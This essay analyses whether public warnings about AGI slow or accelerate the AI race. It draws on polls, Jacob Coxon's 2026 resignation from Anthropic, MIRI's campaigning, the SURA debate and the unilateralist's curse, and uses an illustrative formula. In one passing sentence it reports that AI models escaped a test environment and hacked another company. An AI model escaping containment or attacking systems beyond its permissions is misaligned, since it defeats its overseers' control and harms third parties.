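Some researchers now distinguish between opinions about AI that headlines often combine. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks people whether AI is a risk, whether it needs regulation, and whether their country should work with others even if that means giving up some sovereignty. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI separately from support for banning AI that is smarter than humans. The questions about sovereignty and bans are more useful for judging whether concern about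 AI could support an international agreement, because it is easy to favour regulation in general.

### What surveys can't show about elites

None of these polls shows how a defence minister, a chief executive or a billionaire reacts to the same message. A national sample of 2,000 adults includes few if any of them, and the few who might answer a survey of leaders would have good reasons to hide their plans.

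Officials also face different incentives and have different information. A voter who prefers strict rules risks nothing by saying so, and nobody will blame her if China pulls ahead. An official who slows down an American lab might lose his job over it. He may also have seen secret intelligence about China, and he spends his days with colleagues and lobbyists whom most voters never meet. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, Karnofsky recommends two essays written to persuade such people that being ahead isn't the same as being secure, a point most ordinary readers would accept with less persuasion.

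The gap may be wider in China, where leaders don't face competitive elections. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) found that 80% of just over a thousand students at the country's two most prestigious universities agreed that AI would do more good than harm. Some of these students may run ministries in a few decades, but their answers are weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks today.

Elites' actions are better evidence than poll answers. Court records reveal why a lab's founders thought they were starting it, and budgets show whether a government means what it says. For example, the Pentagon's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, which suggests that officials took the competition with China seriously before either of the 2027 forecasts came out. But such records usually appear years later, and they rarely show which article or briefing changed somebody's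 mind.

On this evidence, attention to AGI has made many more people cautious than aggressive, but the aggressive ones, several of whom started out worried, have probably had a larger effect so far. This conclusion is less certain because people remember the cases that backfired. A new lab leaves a public record, including court filings, but nobody records the investor who read *Superintelligence* and decided not to fund a lab, or the official who quietly dropped a plan. The book also drew many people into safety research, and their influence is harder to trace than Musk's.

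Framing matters, but less than who is listening and what they think they can do. Szilard, Altman and Musk all understood the danger very well, but they raced because they thought somebody worse would otherwise win and nobody could stop him. A more vivid account of the danger wouldn't have changed that, and might have made them hurry. Evidence that Germany or Google was less advanced than they feared, or that an agreement was possible, would have been more likely to slow them down. For people with the power to build AGI, a warning is safer if it comes with a realistic way to stop everyone, including the rival they fear.

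### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives say so more openly in private than to the press.

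By 13 September Coxon's thread had 169 million views, according to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. That was 28 times as many as Jan Leike's posts got when he resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Others had said much the same before, as Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, and Huamani (2026) reports that Coxon was echoing concerns from inside and outside the industry. But Coxon had given up his equity to leave, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed, so it was hard to dismiss him as a salesman. He also posted after a summer in which AI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked another company. People were ready to hear that something was wrong, and another event might well have caused similar alarm that autumn.

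Cautious people inside the lab responded first. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, publicly agreed with Coxon the same night. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic just threatened to kill billions of people*, Newport quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly in the next few years. Newport found this more shocking than the resignation.

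Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He also published a plan under which, in paddo's summary, the company would keep building. Amodei could share all of Coxon's fears and still think the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than without it. If so, further warnings are unlikely to change his mind, because he already believes them. He might reconsider if he thought his rivals would stop too.

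Coxon warned that AI threatens those who build it. This message was well suited to avoiding a race because it gives listeners little reason to want to build AI first. But he delivered it in the kind of viral burst that Karnofsky advises against, since people who hear an argument once and briefly tend to remember only its outline. Forlini (2026) complains that Coxon left the public anxious without telling people what to do.

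The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he did ask a much smaller audience, other staff at the labs, to rethink their work. Few people know how to train a frontier model, and a lab would notice losing fifty of them sooner than another 50 million views. Whether their departure would slow the race depends on where they go. A researcher who leaves for a university takes skill out of the race, whereas one who leaves to found a safer lab may repeat what happened in 2015.

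There is little sign so far that the resignation led anyone to race. President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in the same month (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*), but he had been promising to win the AI race for more than a year and would probably have said it anyway.

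## How do the conditions combine, and where do the main positions disagree?

Coxon's posts reached many kinds of people at once, as most publicity does. Whether a burst of attention like that does more good than harm depends on timelines, spare racing capacity, tractability and audience together. A simple formula shows roughly how they combine. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers:

net value = w·f·t·b − (1 − w)·s·c

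The first half is the good that publicity does, where w is the cautious share of the response (weighted by people's capacity to act rather than their number), f is the chance that policy arrives in time, t is tractability, and b is the benefit of an effective policy. The second half is the harm, where 1 − w is the aggressive share of the response, s is spare racing capacity (from 0 for a saturated race to 1), and c is the harm if racers use all of that capacity.

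Suppose the response is half cautious and half aggressive (w = 0.5), with t = 0.2, b = 10 and c = 4. The last column gives the cautious share at which good and harm would balance.

| Situation | f | s | Good | Harm | Net value | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines, slack race | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 | 64% |
| Long timelines, nearly saturated race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | 31% |
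| Short timelines, nearly saturated race | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 67% |
| Short timelines, slack race | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 | −1.4 | 89% |

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out under roughly the conditions in the top row, when AGI seemed far off and hardly anyone was racing to build it. People who make the saturation argument usually have the second row in mind. But even when the race is nearly saturated, publicity can do more harm than good if policy will probably come too late, because the harm from a little extra racing can outweigh the benefits.

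With short timelines and a nearly saturated race, changing any one input can reverse the answer. The net value rises from −0.2 to +0.16 if 80% of the response is cautious, to +0.1 if t is 0.5, or to +0.05 if c is only 1.5 because new racing has too little time to matter. The harm in this row is exactly twice the good, so doubling f, t or b, or halving s or c, would be enough to break even, and few people can estimate any of these inputs to within a factor of two.

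### When one input changes another

The formula treats its inputs as independent, but publicity can change several of them at once. With long timelines and a nearly saturated race, the net value starts at +0.5. If publicity persuades lenders to pay for more data centres, and s rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the net value falls to −0.1. If it instead leads American officials to announce a race, and Chinese officials trust them less as a result, t might drop from 0.2 to 0.1 and the net value to +0.05. But if each government can see that the other is frightened too, t could rise to 0.3 and the net value to +0.95.

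Someone who shortens their timeline should lower f, c and t together, because rules, new racers and inspection equipment all take time. With f = 0.2, c = 1.5, t = 0.1 and a nearly saturated race, the net value is −0.05, which is too close to zero to support a conclusion.

Because t multiplies the whole benefit, the formula also leaves out any benefit from a national law that works without a treaty. It compares publicity with doing nothing, although the same people could instead work on making AI safe. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated that choice in writing in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*. They revised their statements in response to each other until both were willing to stop, and their positions ended up much closer than they began.

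### Publicity is hard to undo

Waiting is more attractive than the formula suggests, because a campaigner who keeps quiet this year can still speak next year, whereas alarming a defence ministry can't be undone.

Suppose AGI is far off, and speaking about it has a value of +0.5 if the race is nearly saturated and −0.7 if it is slack. For a campaigner who is 80% sure the race is nearly saturated, speaking now has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.26. If she waits a year, learns which state the race is in, and speaks only if it is nearly saturated, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. Waiting is better because she avoids speaking when the race is slack, a mistake she couldn't reverse.

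But waiting a year leaves less time for a law. If f falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while she waits, speaking will be worth only +0.2, and the whole plan of waiting is worth 0.16. She should speak now if she expects f to fall below about 0.73. The example also assumes that she will learn the answer within a year, which is optimistic. Observers have been trying for much longer than that to work out whether China's leaders want AGI.

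Some demands leave more room to change course than others. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) lists among the group's aims making the case for an "off-switch", an ability to halt frontier AI development that governments should set up. A legislature can vote for an off-switch without deciding whether to use it, so a campaign for one does less damage if its forecasts turn out to be wrong.

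### MIRI's case for public alarm

For a long time, MIRI shared the worry that talking about AI's power would speed up the race. Many people there later decided that AI had already attracted so much money and attention that silence no longer helped. In the formula's terms, they came to believe s was low.

In its April 2024 newsletter, MIRI said it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI for a very long time. Its stated objective is to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By 2025, its fundraising appeal described the change as a pivot to "raising an alarm".

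In MIRI's *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) write that they would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. That implies a low f unless governments act much faster than the EU did. MIRI's argument depends more on b. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with roughly today's methods, and think a sufficiently aggressive policy could prevent it.

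Believing that catastrophe is likely without an agreement raises b, the benefit of an agreement, but it also lowers c, the harm from extra racing. Suppose an effective agreement would cut the chance of catastrophe to 5%. A pessimist who puts the chance at 95% without one thinks the agreement would reduce the risk by 90 percentage points, while extra racing could add at most 5. An optimist who puts the chance at 20% thinks the agreement would reduce it by 15 points, and may fear that all-out racing would double the risk, adding 20.

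If timelines are short and the race is nearly saturated, publicity cuts the risk by 1.3 points on the pessimist's numbers and raises it by 1.7 points on the optimist's. The two could agree about China, Congress and the labs' finances and still disagree about whether to speak publicly. Someone who thinks the race is almost certain to end in extinction has little reason to fear making it slightly worse, except that racing could bring the disaster forward, leaving people fewer years to live and less time to prevent it.

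MIRI also thinks t is higher than many people assume. One of its memos, updated in October 2026, collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures as evidence that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. The memo helps rebut the claim that China would never talk, but it is weaker evidence that China would accept inspectors or limits on training.

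There is better evidence that MIRI's message reaches beyond its usual supporters. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) note in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio praised the book, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January. MIRI's June update, *Announcing* (2026), adds that Neil deGrasse Tyson ended a public debate by backing a treaty to ban superintelligence. None of these people could stop a training run themselves, though Sherman could vote for a law that would.

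In November MIRI launched an advertising campaign with plans for cinemas and outdoor sites in New York. rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, objects that the advert never explains why superintelligence would kill anyone and never defines the word, which viewers may think is Trump's new name for AI. The advert shows people what they would lose, but they already know that extinction is bad. Another commenter replied that the advert seemed fine because plenty of people already distrust AI companies and know the idea that AI might kill everyone.

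Both could be right about different viewers. The advert is a reminder for people who already know the argument, but others may learn only that companies are close to building something extraordinary. Karnofsky warned that this half of the message spreads too easily. In New York, the viewers who don't know the argument also include many investors.

### Those who want to win

People who argue for racing usually assume a very low t, as in Bessent's claim that China won't pause. If t is zero, the first half of the formula is also zero, and no amount of public concern can help through an agreement.

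People who want America to win also disagree about the sign of c, because they count it as a benefit if America uses its spare capacity to get to AGI first. Suppose they value this at 4, so that c = −4. Even with t = 0, the net value of publicity is then +0.4 in a nearly saturated race and +1.6 in a slack one. MIRI thinks a slack race makes a warning very dangerous, but they see it as an opportunity. They would like more publicity about AGI, but they want it to excite people rather than frighten them.

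This works only if the right country does the extra racing. If half of the aggressive response comes from China, and America counts China's gain as a loss of 4, that loss cancels America's own gain of 4. The only remaining effect is that both sides race more hurriedly. MIRI's Rob Bensinger argued against Aschenbrenner in 2024 that the US government shouldn't race at all.

Others would go ahead even if no rival existed. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy thinks AI's rapid progress depends on a wave of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter". If this is right, b itself could be negative, and a successful campaign would be a disaster.

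In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk of a pause lasting far too long, because people are unlikely to forget about such a valuable technology. She adds that the harm from regulating AI too heavily is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too lightly.

Grace's argument is stronger. Even wolajacy expects chips to keep improving after the funding runs out. At OpenAI's recent growth rate of fourfold a year, a lab's computing power grows a thousandfold in five years. If computing per dollar doubled every two or three years and budgets never grew again, the same increase would take twenty to thirty years. Many people alive now would miss out on whatever superintelligence might have done for them, but the delay would not be permanent.

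### A fallback for when the agreement fails

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, would prefer an agreement but doubts one will happen. He objects to a strategy he calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives his definition of SURA as the view that safety-minded companies should stop, their safety-minded employees should quit and safety-minded countries should restrict AI, whatever their rivals do.

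Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, the fallback is Plan C, in which the most careful companies try to stay ahead and use their lead to make AI safer before releasing it. Plan A needs public awareness, educated politicians and better ways to verify an agreement, while Plan C needs companies full of people who care about alignment. Alexander thinks that SURA removes those people from the companies, and that much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C.

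The formula has no term for this kind of damage. With long timelines and a nearly saturated race, f × t is 18%, so there is no agreement in time at least 82% of the time. If publicity makes the fallback worse by more than about 0.6 in those cases, it cancels the net value of +0.5. That is fairly modest damage on a scale where an effective policy is worth 10.

But most of the damage Alexander describes comes from telling careful people to stop, and a campaign can raise awareness without doing that. Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He still expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance, though he says it isn't clear whether the net effect would be positive or negative.

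In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) defends a less drastic way to stop. A lab announces that it has paused its capabilities work and moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else pauses, it resumes that work. The lab keeps its careful researchers, so the fallback remains available. Rivals also learn that the lab is worried enough to give something up, which is more convincing than a speech and could raise t.

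Irving also doubts that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do than to get them to pause first. A company that made such a promise would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had paused, and companies rarely act on evidence like that. A company that pauses first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C looks much like an ordinary race. He compares it with a tech entrepreneur's openly jingoistic call to win and finds the two plans nearly the same, because in both the good side has to build dangerous AI quickly so that it has time to act before the bad side catches up.

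In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes Alexander's reply that his first choice is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause that the most safety-minded companies agree among themselves. This position differs from wanting to win whatever happens, but a rival can't easily see the difference. A Chinese lab watching Anthropic build as fast as it can has no way to tell whether Anthropic is racing reluctantly or eagerly, so Plan C may lower the chance of Plan A.

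### Working quietly with officials

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's book came out, Anton Leicht opposes a plan to make AI safety a widespread concern and then organise the people who care about it into a constituency that can put pressure on policymakers. He expects the plan to change the debate for the worse, and compares it to summoning spirits that the field can't control.

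If a movement's members care more about jobs or data centres than about losing control of AI, politicians may satisfy them with laws that do little for safety. If this cuts b from 10 to 4, the net value with long timelines and a nearly saturated race falls from +0.5 to −0.04, even though the campaign was popular and the law passed in time.

Grace doesn't think that involving the public is very dangerous, and disagrees with those who treat the public as an unpredictable force best left undisturbed. Transformer argues that a broader base of support may be the only way for the field to get what it wants. Leicht himself admits that safety advocates had won little recently, so quiet persuasion wasn't obviously working either.

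Briefings let a campaigner choose the audience, which should raise w, but they reach fewer people. Suppose briefings have w = 0.8 and produce a tenth as much response as a mass campaign with w = 0.5. If timelines are short and the race is nearly saturated, the briefings are worth about +0.02 and the mass campaign −0.2. If timelines are long, the briefings are worth +0.13 and the mass campaign +0.5, and the briefings would have to produce at least 39% as much response as the mass campaign to match it. Briefings are therefore safer when mass publicity might do harm, but they lose much of the benefit when it would do good.

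Briefings can reach a sizable share of a legislature. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026) describes a year of work in Canada for ControlAI, a campaign group. Working mostly alone, he gave more than 200 briefings and spoke to over 135 senators and members of parliament, nearly a third of the total, for at least half an hour each. These private meetings also produced public support, with more than 40 parliamentarians now publicly backing the group's statement.

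Canada is an unusually safe place to try this because it has no lab near the frontier and its legislators could hardly join the race, whereas officials in Washington or Beijing could. Altman's 2017 warning to American intelligence officials was also private, and he was asking for money to compete. A private briefing for an audience like that may have a lower w than a television interview, and nobody outside the room can correct its errors.

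### The unilateralist's curse

People on every side of this dispute can act without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why that can go badly even when everyone means well. What they call the unilateralist's curse is that if several people can each take a step that affects them all, and each relies on her own judgement, the step will be taken more often than is best.

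Suppose five campaigners each consider publishing a vivid forecast that would do harm. Each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If they decide separately, there is a 67% chance that at least one of them publishes it. With ten campaigners, the chance is 89%. If the five vote and follow the majority, the chance falls to 6%.

*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the "winner's curse" at an auction. The winner has usually made the highest estimate of the item's value, and so may well have paid too much. Similarly, the person who publishes first tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

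Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such cases. They could instead vote, discuss the decision first or defer to the others. Learning what the others think can greatly change a campaigner's estimate. Suppose the forecast is equally likely to do good or harm, and each of five campaigners judges correctly 80% of the time. A campaigner who knows only her own opinion should be 80% confident in it. If she favours publishing and then learns that the other four independently judged it harmful, she should put the chance that it would do good at about 1.5%.

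But the campaigner has to know why the others are quiet. If they are silent out of loyalty to friends at the labs, one of the motives Grace listed, their silence is not evidence about the forecast, and she should still be 80% confident. A norm of silence also hides the disagreement that would show whether the norm is wrong.

*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) suggests that people's ordinary tendency to go along with a group could already correct for the unilateralist's curse, in which case adding a deliberate principle of conformity would overcorrect. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle.

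Silence can also be a unilateral error. Suppose the forecast would do good, and the five campaigners agree that any one of them may block it. If each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 67% chance that at least one will block it. Someone with inside knowledge can also withhold a warning alone. A researcher who has seen a lab ignore a dangerous test result, and says nothing because her colleagues say nothing, is deciding for everyone the system might harm.

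The curse is a stronger objection to speaking when the speaker is alone and the audience knows little. It was a better argument in 2014 than it is now. MIRI's list of updates from autumn 2026 mentions that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees have called for a possible slowdown, so a researcher who asks for one today is hardly going against her whole profession. Her warning probably also draws less new attention than the first few did. She should still be careful about making a new claim that few colleagues believe, for example that China is months away from AGI.

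Building AGI is itself a step that one group can take on behalf of everybody else. If five labs each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging that their next system is safe to build, the chance that at least one goes ahead is again 67%. A warning could lower that chance a great deal if it leads governments to require a joint decision, but raises it to 74% if it only inspires a sixth lab.
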